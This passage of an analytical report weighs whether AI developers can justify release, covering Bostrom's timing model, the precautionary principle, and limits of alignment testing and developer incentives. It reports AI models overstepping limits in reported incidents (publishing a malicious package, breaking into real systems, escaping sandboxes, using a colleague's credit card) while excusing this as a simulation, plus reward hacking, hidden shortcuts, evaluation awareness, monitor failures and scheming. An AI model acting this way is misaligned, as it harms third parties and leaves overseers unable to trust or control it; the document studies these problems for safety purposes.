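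In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that delay can do enormous harm, whereas this section has so far treated that harm as small compared with a possible catastrophe. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might be able to cure. Those deaths are also irreversible. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

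His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. He assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. The launch then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. With a more modest benefit, the limit is lower. If a successful launch raised the average remaining life only to 60 years, x would have to be below a third.

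Bostrom's figure comes from the same arithmetic as the 0.1% in the earlier example, but it is very different because he assigns different values to the possible gain and loss. In his model, each person risks 40 years of life for a chance to gain another 1,360. In the earlier example, the possible loss was a thousand times the benefit.

Bostrom's values don't fit an ordinary release very well. If Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 three months later, that probably would not have delayed a cure for ageing by three months, because much of the useful research could have continued, perhaps with the model itself, while Anthropic limited outside access. A delay does the sort of harm Bostrom describes only if it slows overall progress toward superintelligence.

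Bostrom also counts only the interests of people alive now. If future generations also matter, the loss from extinction far exceeds 40 years per person, and L becomes much larger. He acknowledges this and cites his 2003 work, which concluded that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. He stresses in the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the analysis leaves out other important factors.

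In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries about being killed by AI before he turns 65. According to Bostrom, older people generally have more reason than younger ones to want an early launch, though he recognises that people may also care about their grandchildren or disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

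The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, since a patient can refuse an operation but the public can't refuse a company's launch.

Bostrom's more detailed models also give less support to haste than the 97% figure suggests. In these models, people can delay launch while safety work reduces the risk. The best delay is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. A short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and there is little point in waiting if there is almost none, unless the risk is so high that launching is never worthwhile. Bostrom expects progress to be especially fast just after the system is built, because researchers can then study the system itself. For many of the values he tries, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

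In one version, the decision-maker starts out not knowing whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and runs a new safety test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a risk of 30% fails a test 30% of the time. Launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing is the best policy, and does better than any launch date fixed in advance. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

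Even a critic of long pauses sees value in waiting once there is a finished system to test, which is much the same situation a developer faces before an irreversible release.

Pauses can also go wrong in many ways. Bostrom lists more than a dozen, including pausing so early that people lose patience before a later pause would help, and pushing the work towards less scrupulous developers. These problems mostly apply to pauses across a whole country or industry. A company that spends two more months testing one model risks fewer of them, although competition may make waiting more harmful.

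A company partly controls how expensive a pause is. In its original 2023 framework, Anthropic committed to managing its plans and finances so that it could afford one. Collman and colleagues criticise the company for later removing this commitment, which no other framework they reviewed had included. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing to improve safety, even in cases that its specific commitments don't cover. But a company that hasn't saved for a pause will find it expensive, and may give the expense as a reason not to pause.

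### The precautionary principle

Some people would prefer a simpler rule for catastrophic risks, the strong precautionary principle, which holds that nobody should take an action that might cause serious harm until they have shown that it is safe. Applied to AI, this rule would prevent a developer from using a large but speculative benefit to justify risking everyone's lives.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, releasing a model that is very good at finding software flaws may help criminals attack hospitals, but withholding it may leave hospitals unaware of flaws that criminals discover by other means. Either choice might cause serious harm and neither is proven safe, so the principle rules out both. People who think it favours one of them are usually looking at only some of the risks.

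Treating the loss, L, as infinite leads to the same problem. Collman and colleagues emphasise that the possible harm from frontier AI has no clear upper bound short of extinction. But if L were infinite, a developer would have to refuse any release with a nonzero chance of catastrophe, even one in a trillion. It would also have to release the model if withholding it carried any chance of an equally bad outcome. The comparison is therefore useful only if L is finite, however large.

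Sunstein still defended narrower versions of the precautionary principle for catastrophic and irreversible harms, partly because it can be worth giving something up to keep options open. In the hospital example, the developer could give the model to a few trusted security teams first. This would reduce the harm from withholding it and leave the developer free to decide about a wider release later.

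That approach also addresses much of the objection that delay does irreversible harm too. Some people will die during a delay, and any fair comparison has to count those deaths. But the developer can end the delay on any day if it proves more harmful than expected, while it can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them.

### When nobody can state the probability

All of these calculations need a value for p, and there may be no good way to get one for the worst outcomes. Aviation regulators have records of millions of flights, but no comparable record exists for losses of control over superintelligent AI. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can create a false sense of precision by hiding how uncertain it is.

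A developer that first calculates the acceptable risk for a release may not need an exact estimate of the actual risk. If the limit is one in a million and the evidence can't rule out a risk of one in a thousand, the developer hasn't shown that the release meets the limit, whatever the true risk is.

Uncertainty about p can also raise the overall probability of catastrophe. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that its tests are sound, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a million if they are sound but 1% if they are worthless. The overall probability is then about 0.1%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the tests are worthless. Anthropic similarly raised its rating for misalignment risk in August 2026 because of "increased uncertainty" after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

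In this example, better results on the same tests would hardly help. Even if they lowered the one-in-a-million figure to one in a billion, the overall probability would still be about 0.1%. To lower it to 0.01%, the developer would have to be about 99% confident that its tests could detect a dangerous model.

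## What alignment evidence can show before release

Premise B is that a developer's own evidence can show that the probability of catastrophe is below the threshold. To test this separately from the question of trust, suppose that the developer runs every test it can think of, publishes all the results and interprets them fairly. Its evidence could still be too weak, because nobody can observe misalignment directly. Staff see what a model writes and does in the situations they test, but they have to infer what it would do in others.

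### Anthropic's argument of August 2026

The misalignment argument in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which thezvi goes through claim by claim, is a detailed public attempt at this inference for Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. Such a computation may leave no visible trace, so good behaviour alone can't rule out misalignment.

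Anthropic then divides the risk that arises without anyone intending it into three parts: misalignment it already has reason to think exists, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (it appears across a broad range of situations), and unknown misalignment that appears only in narrow circumstances. It treats each part as a product:

probability that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

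Anthropic describes these factors in words, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, a 20% chance that the tendency would lead to catastrophe if nobody intervened, and a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.1%. But monitoring would probably also miss a tendency that every test had missed, which is thezvi's objection to Anthropic's claim that the company is "somewhat likely" to contain unknown pervasive misalignment. If the safeguards would fail half the time in that case, the probability of catastrophe rises to 0.5%.

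Anthropic's argument relies most heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If the claim is true, a lack of warning signs is good evidence that nothing is seriously wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims fail if this one is false. The company bases the claim on tests in which the models were bad at reasoning without leaving a trace, omitting things from their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to hide them in these tests.

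Anthropic has four main kinds of evidence that its models have no dangerous hidden goals.

### Experience with earlier models

Many people have used Anthropic's earlier models, sometimes for high-stakes work, and the company has seen no sign that any of them consistently pursued a dangerous goal. It infers that its training process tends to produce models without such goals, and that a new model trained similarly probably lacks them too.

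The inference from earlier models to a new one gets weaker the more they differ. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 says this is "not a fully general form of argument" and works only if the earlier model had similar training and was not dramatically less capable. Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* gives the argument less weight for Claude Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases.

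The inference would also fail if someone had tampered with the new model's training data, or if an earlier model had a dangerous goal but didn't act on it for fear of getting caught. In the second case, months of good behaviour would be weak evidence of alignment, because a patient misaligned model would behave like an aligned one. Anthropic considers this scenario very unlikely, since it would expect less careful models to have been caught first.

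That reply assumes the company would notice a slip. thezvi doubts it, because Anthropic's models had attacked real systems during tests and the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective search.

### Attempts to produce misaligned models

Anthropic's researchers have also trained misaligned models on purpose, partly to learn how easily misalignment could arise by accident. Anthropic reports that small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce a consistent or well-hidden bad goal. One model behaved unacceptably only in some settings, and models trained to lie about certain subjects readily admitted it when pressed. In another experiment, researchers used heavy-handed methods to give a model a hidden objective, then needed intensive further training to stop it from confessing. Anthropic infers that accidental misalignment would probably be clumsy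 and fairly easy to spot.

Most of these experiments used models between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were much less capable than the models of 2026. Anthropic conceded in April that this "significantly limits" its confidence that the findings apply to Mythos Preview. The researchers also tried only some of the ways training can go wrong. Their failure to produce a subtle problem is evidence about those methods, but a real accident might happen in another way.

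Anthropic's September assessment of the cybersecurity incidents describes a newer, less comforting experiment, a simplified simulation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack. Researchers also trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. That variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Ordinary training can include such tasks by mistake. In its August report, Anthropic was already less confident in this part of its argument because of the real attack.

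### Scrutiny of the training process

A developer can also examine what the training rewards. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an earlier model read the code of each training environment and estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely the environment was to encourage power-seeking or broad goals in the outside world. The grader failed to run on a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18. Anthropic infers that its training does little to encourage such goals.

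Some kinds of misalignment would leave no sign in the training data. According to Anthropic, a model might keep a bad habit from pretraining, or generalize badly from examples that each look harmless. It might also already be misaligned and deliberately behave well during training. Anthropic expects the first two problems to be inconsistent rather than strategic, and therefore less dangerous.

Staff can miss problems that do leave signs. Anthropic had not measured how well its checks of training environments worked, and it knew that some faulty environments had got through before it trained Mythos Preview. It also found errors in its monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed significant risks at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

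Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of training episodes, or 250 per million, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation. It once used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket, reasoning that it was only in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). Some of these tasks had no legitimate solution because the environments were faulty. Anthropic searched the training data for the cause of the model's later misbehaviour but could not identify a single cause.

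Much of this scrutiny relies on reading what a model writes while it reasons, and training can make that writing less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An honest reviewer who read only the reasoning would have greatly overestimated how fast the problem was shrinking. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its training had also put grading pressure on written reasoning, as thezvi notes.

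### The alignment assessment

The remaining evidence comes from testing the finished model. An automated auditor puts it through simulated scenarios, researchers examine its internal workings, staff monitor early use, and outsiders run their own tests. If none of them finds a dangerous goal, Anthropic infers that the model probably doesn't have one.

The assessment can also compare models. On the automated audit, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't check, but less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints.

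Alignment tests can miss important differences between versions of a model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and was rewarded there only for accepting failure. Staff had weak evidence that this practice made the model lazy, and they found the version without it much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers this a mistake that probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. In a later test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10, a version trained on a broader set of impossible tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5.

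The worst of the cybersecurity incidents involved Mythos 5 and happened during a capture-the-flag exercise. The model, which wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

In July, Anthropic said its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that this explanation relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. This did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the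 incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. It admitted that its auditing before release "did not warn us" that misalignment this severe was present.

The assessment was partly right. Anthropic found no sign in the incidents of a goal beyond the assigned exercise or an attempt to evade oversight, and it had reported milder forms of both problems before. But it had underestimated how much harm a model could do without a secret plan.

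The Mythos 5 incident also suggests that a model may escape detection without being skilled at deception, so a lack of covert capabilities offers only limited reassurance. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the record of the incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic found no attempt to fool the monitor. Newer monitors that can stop a run in progress caught these behaviours reliably.

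### The change from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" after the cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, it judged that its claims still implied a "very low" risk from its eight routes to disaster, but chose "low" out of caution because it was less certain of the argument as a whole. thezvi thinks "low" would be the right rating even for someone who broadly accepted every claim, given how much could be wrong with the model of the risk.

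Anthropic had narrowed another claim earlier in the year. In the original April report, it said it had an achievable path to making progress fast enough to keep risks low. In a corrected version, it described an achievable path only to "significant improvement", at least on the failures it had identified. The correction leaves open whether there is also a path for failures nobody has identified.

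Changes in the ratings are hard to interpret because the ratings aren't tied to numbers. In June, Anthropic corrected the rating in the summary of the Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low", to match the main text. Less than two months later, the rating became "low", which could mean that the estimated probability had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

### Counting clean tests

Some of the uncertainty would remain even if the tests were perfect, simply because there are too few of them. Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of a clean record is

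(1 − f)ⁿ

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 6,000 clean tests, that bound is 0.05%, or 500 failures per million tasks. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10 million would take 30 million clean tests.

Most failures are not catastrophes, and five hundred of them might all be badly written emails. A developer that relies on this needs separate evidence of how bad a failure could be, because the number of tests passed doesn't measure severity.

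The cybersecurity incidents show how easily this kind of testing can miss a rare problem. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents involving six runs in all, or about one run in 23,500. If that were the true rate, 6,000 tests under the same conditions would have less than a one in four chance of including even one such run.

The 3/n bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Anthropic's test of biased reasoning, for example, consisted of 12 scenarios run five times each. If a model behaves in much the same way on every run of a scenario, the 60 results provide little more evidence than 12 would. Similarly, a developer could run thousands of variations on a few ideas and learn much less than it would from the same number of independent tests.

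A good result can also be luck. One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When researchers re-ran it from that point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of runs.

Above all, the bound applies only to tasks that resemble the tests. If a model behaves differently when it detects signs of testing, even 30 million tests without a failure might reveal little about how it behaves in ordinary use.

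### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is dangerous, and has a test that safe models pass 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass is about ten times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. With this likelihood ratio, a single pass lowers the probability of danger from 5% to about 0.5%. If a dangerous model could recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time, the ratio would be about 1.1, and a pass would lower the probability only to about 4.6%.

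It matters little whether evaluation awareness distorts the results of safe models. thezvi disputes Anthropic's claim that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessment, and argues that it would undermine the assessment much more if the model were dangerous.

A model can behave worse when it believes it is being tested, according to measurements from September 2026, although the usual worry is that it will behave better. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, such as breaking into another party's system or planting a malicious package. In 76% of those harmful runs, its written reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people it met as bots or actors.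 Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively, and only after writing that the environment was simulated.

These models were right that the environment was a simulation. They might have behaved well in a real one, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. But a model given an impossible task may also use the idea of a simulation as an excuse. The original incident provides some evidence of this. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence without the context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

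A model's sincere belief that it is in a simulation does little to protect others if the belief is wrong. Anthropic suspects that training mostly in simulated environments may have biased its models towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might avoid part of this problem. A model that recognises a test can control what it writes but may not be able to control every internal trace of what it is doing.

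Blind auditing experiments test whether people can find a model's hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it.

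The experiment is good evidence that access matters and that auditors can sometimes find a planted objective. It can't show how often they would miss an accidental one. The researchers had put documents related to the objective into the training data, where the auditors could search for them, and an objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents.

Interpretability was less decisive in the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic's analysis "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state reflected. Its researchers had a full transcript of a known incident, yet they sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and what the evidence implied. Before a release, researchers have to look for problems without knowing whether or where they exist, so for now interpretability can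 strengthen the other evidence but can't replace it.

### How far alignment training carries over

A developer would have less reason to worry about untested situations if good behaviour reliably carried over to them from training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that some of it does. In experiments with older Claude models, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

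Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits. A developer therefore can't tell from a better score alone whether the model has become safer or merely learned to handle that kind of test.

Results on problems that nobody trained for are more informative. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents, yet its newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better on the test than Mythos 5, averaging about 1.7 and 1.6 respectively. This suggests that broader changes in training had also reduced biased reasoning. But Anthropic has since made the incident scenarios a standard part of its pre-release tests. If staff now adjust training until the models pass them, later passes will be weaker evidence.

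thezvi applies similar reasoning to the eight routes to disaster in the August report. Showing that the company can handle eight dangers it has listed is good evidence about an unlisted one only if the company had not prepared for those eight in particular.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training can carry over to very different situations. But before an irreversible release, the developer needs good reason to think that the training will carry over to every situation where a failure could be catastrophic.

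### Whether a developer can rule out hidden misalignment

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that if companies soon build AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work, they are unlikely to produce a convincing safety case for it. The case would have to show that the total existential risk a company creates over its lifetime is below about 0.25%.

The central difficulty is scheming, in which a model with hidden aims behaves well as a strategy. Greenblatt considers scheming reasonably likely before seeing evidence about a particular model. Good behaviour is weak evidence against it, since a schemer would behave well too. Even if the model's design, experiments with deliberately misaligned models, and observed behaviour were all favourable, he could imagine lowering the probability of scheming only to about 3%. He puts the chance of such good evidence at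 roughly 15%.

To get from 3% to 0.25%, the company would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1. Greenblatt doubts that interpretability will improve enough in time to provide it. The company could also use control, which means limiting and monitoring a model so that it can't do serious harm even if it is scheming. But Greenblatt thinks there may be a 40% chance that no company could feasibly reduce the risk tenfold this way without making itself uncompetitive. Overall, if companies build this kind of AI within four years, he puts the chance that they make such a safety case successfully at below 20%.

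His argument could hold even if the AI would probably be safe. A company might rightly believe that its model has an 80% chance of being safe and still have no way to find out whether it is.

These figures are personal estimates, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. Someone who thought the favourable evidence would leave only a 1% chance of scheming would need a further likelihood ratio of about 4 to 1. Ratios from independent kinds of evidence also multiply, so four kinds with a ratio of 2 each would give a combined ratio of 16. But the four kinds in Anthropic's argument are not fully independent, because a model that could hide its aims well enough would weaken most of them at once.

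The best reply to Greenblatt is that a developer doesn't have to rule out hidden aims if it can show that the model couldn't successfully act on them. Abilities are generally easier to test than motives. Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities and Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming are both arguments of this kind. The reply is fairly strong for a model with clear weaknesses, but such a model may be less capable than the AI Greenblatt has in mind.

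A safety argument based on a model's limited abilities becomes weaker as models improve. In February, Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 relied partly on the model's limited ability to carry out long tasks. Each run in the cybersecurity incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

The argument that a model is safe because it is monitored or too weak to do harm works much better when the model stays on the developer's own servers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without a monitor and train it until it is capable of harm. A developer that wants to publish weights therefore has to rely more on evidence about the model's aims, which Greenblatt considers very hard to obtain.

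### Conditions that first arise after release

Testing a model in one situation may reveal little about how it will behave in another, even when the two look similar. Anthropic ran its models through three simulations based partly on the cybersecurity incidents of 2026 and got very different results.

| Simulated situation and behaviour | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercise: severely harmful action | 82% | 31% | 33% |
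| Coding tasks: attempt to leave the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Hugging Face scenario: attack on the site | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A developer that had run only the Hugging Face scenario would have found nothing wrong with Mythos 5. The percentages are uncertain, because the automated auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in real use. But even rough results show that a model that behaves well on one kind of task may misbehave on another.

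Anthropic knew to build these simulations because the incidents had already happened. Before then, it had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It now plans to test models on runs of thousands of steps, on impossible tasks and in groups of agents. These additions should catch more problems, although Anthropic expects other gaps remain.

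Some conditions are very hard to create before release. thezvi points out that a model's misbehaviour might depend on whether it is confident that it isn't being tested, or on whether it has a great deal to gain. A developer can try to build a test realistic enough to fool the model, but this gets harder as models get better at noticing details. The developer also can't safely give a model real control over a company or a power grid to see what happens. It can simulate the opportunity, but must then assume that the model would treat a real one the same way.

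Other conditions don't exist until many people use the model. Customers connect it to software the developer has never seen, and copies of it work alongside other companies' agents. Some people spend months looking for ways around its safeguards. A developer can anticipate some of this with a limited release, but a few hundred vetted users won't try everything that millions of people will.

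## How a developer's incentives affect its evidence

Premise C is that others can rely on how the developer selects and interprets its evidence. It could be false even if the tests were excellent, because the people who choose and interpret them work for a company that gains from a release.

A developer can have a great deal of money at stake in its safety findings. In June 2026 Bloomberg broadcast a profile called *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*. At that valuation, a safety finding that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost its owners almost $10 billion. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling people about a $30 trillion market for its products. Karpf argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable, and asks whether such an industry should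 police itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares part of this worry. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks worse.

### Bias without dishonesty

Financial incentives can bias evidence even when no one lies. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the stages at which a drug company can influence a study, from framing the question and choosing the design to selectively reporting favourable results and putting "spin" on the conclusions. An AI developer can influence its own safety studies at the same stages.

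A developer decides which safety tests to run on its model and how much effort to put into them. When staff measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon, a low score favors release, and they can get one by giving the model poor tools or too little time. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on a virology task with a threshold of 0.80, and a slightly weaker set-up might have produced a score below the threshold. If Anthropic had reported 0.79, few readers could have told whether the model or the set-up was responsible.

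Staff also decide when to stop looking for errors in their tests. When a model fails a test, they sensibly check whether the test was broken, and sometimes they find that it was. They seldom do the same when the model passes. They will therefore correct more of the errors that count against the model than of those that count in its favour.

Ambiguous results leave even more room for incentives to influence a developer's conclusions. Anthropic faced a close decision when it chose the more usable version of Mythos 5 despite slightly worse alignment scores. Its reading of the scores was defensible, and one such decision doesn't prove bias. But if a company made ten close decisions, each reasonable on its own, and each raised the risk by 10%, the total risk would be about 2.6 times as high.

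The developer also chooses what to publish. Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes this admission and infers that a report's length doesn't show how complete it is. A company with 200 results, half of them bad, could publish the 100 good ones and look safer than a company that ran 20 tests and disclosed its single failure. thezvi found the August risk report moderately reassuring, but only by presuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

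The developer may even decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that organisations with an interest in deploying AI are setting this threshold themselves. They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power, that in a democracy technologists measure the risk and society decides how much of it to accept. They also argue that AI companies have loosened terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), so that these terms make the companies' work sound more rigorous than it is.

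The paper is mainly about military AI, and it treats existential risk as speculative, which many people who also distrust self-interested companies would dispute. The objection holds whether or not the risk is speculative, because an accurate test result can mislead if the company that wanted to pass also set the pass mark.

### How much a reported pass is worth

Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes it 5% of the time. A pass is then 19 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, a likelihood ratio of 19. If readers initially think there is a 10% chance that the model is unsafe, an honestly reported pass lowers this to 0.6%.

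A failure might become a reported pass because staff blame the test environment, leave the test out of the report and publish a later one instead, or decide that the failure wasn't real. If this happened to one failure in five, an unsafe model would get a reported pass 24% of the time (5% plus a fifth of the other 95%), and a safe model would get one 96% of the time. The likelihood ratio would fall to 4, and a pass would leave a 2.7% chance that the model is unsafe, more than four times as high as before.

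A better test would hardly help. Even if the test never made a mistake, an unsafe model would still get a reported pass a fifth of the time, so the likelihood ratio couldn't exceed 5. Lowering the probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to 0.1% requires a ratio of about 111, so even with a perfect test, no more than about one failure in 111 could become a reported pass. Lowering the probability to one in a million would reduce that limit to about one in 111,000.

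Running more tests might not help either, because readers' doubts are usually about the company. Suppose they think there is a one-in-five chance that this developer would find a way to report a pass whatever happened, and that otherwise it reports everything honestly. A single reported pass still has a ratio of 4. Ten reported passes out of ten have a ratio of only about 3.4, so they are slightly less reassuring than one. This is because an honest developer with a safe model would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten tests, so a perfect record makes it somewhat more likely that the developer would have reported passes regardless. If each failure instead had its own separate one-in-five chance of turning into a pass, the ratios from several tests would multiply, and ten passes would be very strong evidence.

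A developer that publishes embarrassing results gives readers some reason to believe its other results. thezvi came to think better of Anthropic's reports for roughly this reason.

### Testing again until the model passes

Developers retrain models that fail a test and then test them again, as they should. But suppose the retraining doesn't work and the model stays unsafe. It still has a 5% chance of passing in each round. Over ten independent rounds, the probability that it passes at least once is

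1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If the developer publishes only the passing result, a reader who assumes there was only one round of testing will put the chance that the model is unsafe at 0.6%. A reader who knew that the developer was prepared to run up to ten rounds, and that retraining had no effect, would put it at about 4.3%.

Retraining usually has some effect. If each round has a 10% chance of making an unsafe model safe, and the developer continues until the model passes, about a third of the models that were unsafe at the start will still be unsafe at release. If each round has a 50% chance, the share falls to about a tenth. The share depends on how likely retraining is to fix the model before it passes by chance. Retraining aimed at the test itself could be worse, because it may make the model more likely to pass without making it any safer.

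A developer can publish misleading safety evidence without intending to. In each round of testing, the staff fix the problem they found and check whether the fix worked, which is good engineering. The published result misleads only because readers can't see the earlier rounds.

### What readers can infer from silence

Readers who suspect that a company is hiding bad results can treat silence as a bad sign. In economic theory, this can be enough to make the company disclose everything. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a seller who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them.

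Suppose every AI developer has a safety score between 0 and 1, all scores are equally likely, and readers know that each developer has one. If only developers with scores above 0.5 published, readers would expect a silent developer to have about 0.25, so a developer with 0.49 would do better to publish. Once everyone above 0.25 published, readers would expect about 0.125 from the silent ones, and more of them would publish. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

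The argument breaks down if readers don't know whether the result exists. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer never ran the test, and that it can't prove this. A silent developer might then have something to hide or might have nothing to report. Let x be the lowest score that a developer would publish. At that score, it must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so x has to equal the score that readers expect from a silent developer:

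x = (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8x × x/2) / (0.2 + 0.8x)

The solution is about 0.31, so developers can hide almost the worst third of results, even from readers who understand the developers' strategy. If there were a 50% chance that the test was never run, they could hide any result below 0.41.

People outside a frontier developer are in a similar position. They often don't know which internal tests the company ran, how many versions it tried or what it looked for and didn't find, so they can't tell whether the company left a result out or never ran the test.

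Control over publication can also change what a developer builds. A company might have to choose between a familiar training method that reliably produces a model with a score of 0.6 and an experimental one that is equally likely to produce 0.9 or 0.2. The experimental method is worse on average, at 0.55. But if the company can withhold a score of 0.2, and readers assume 0.5 when they hear nothing, the experimental method gives it an average reputation of 0.7. If readers assumed 0.2 instead, that average would fall to 0.55, and the familiar method would be better for the company's reputation.

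### Research by a company that wants approval

A company that publishes all its results can still skew its evidence by choosing when to stop testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) analyses an "informer" who carries out costly research step by step to persuade an evaluator to approve something. The paper applies this analysis to drug approval.

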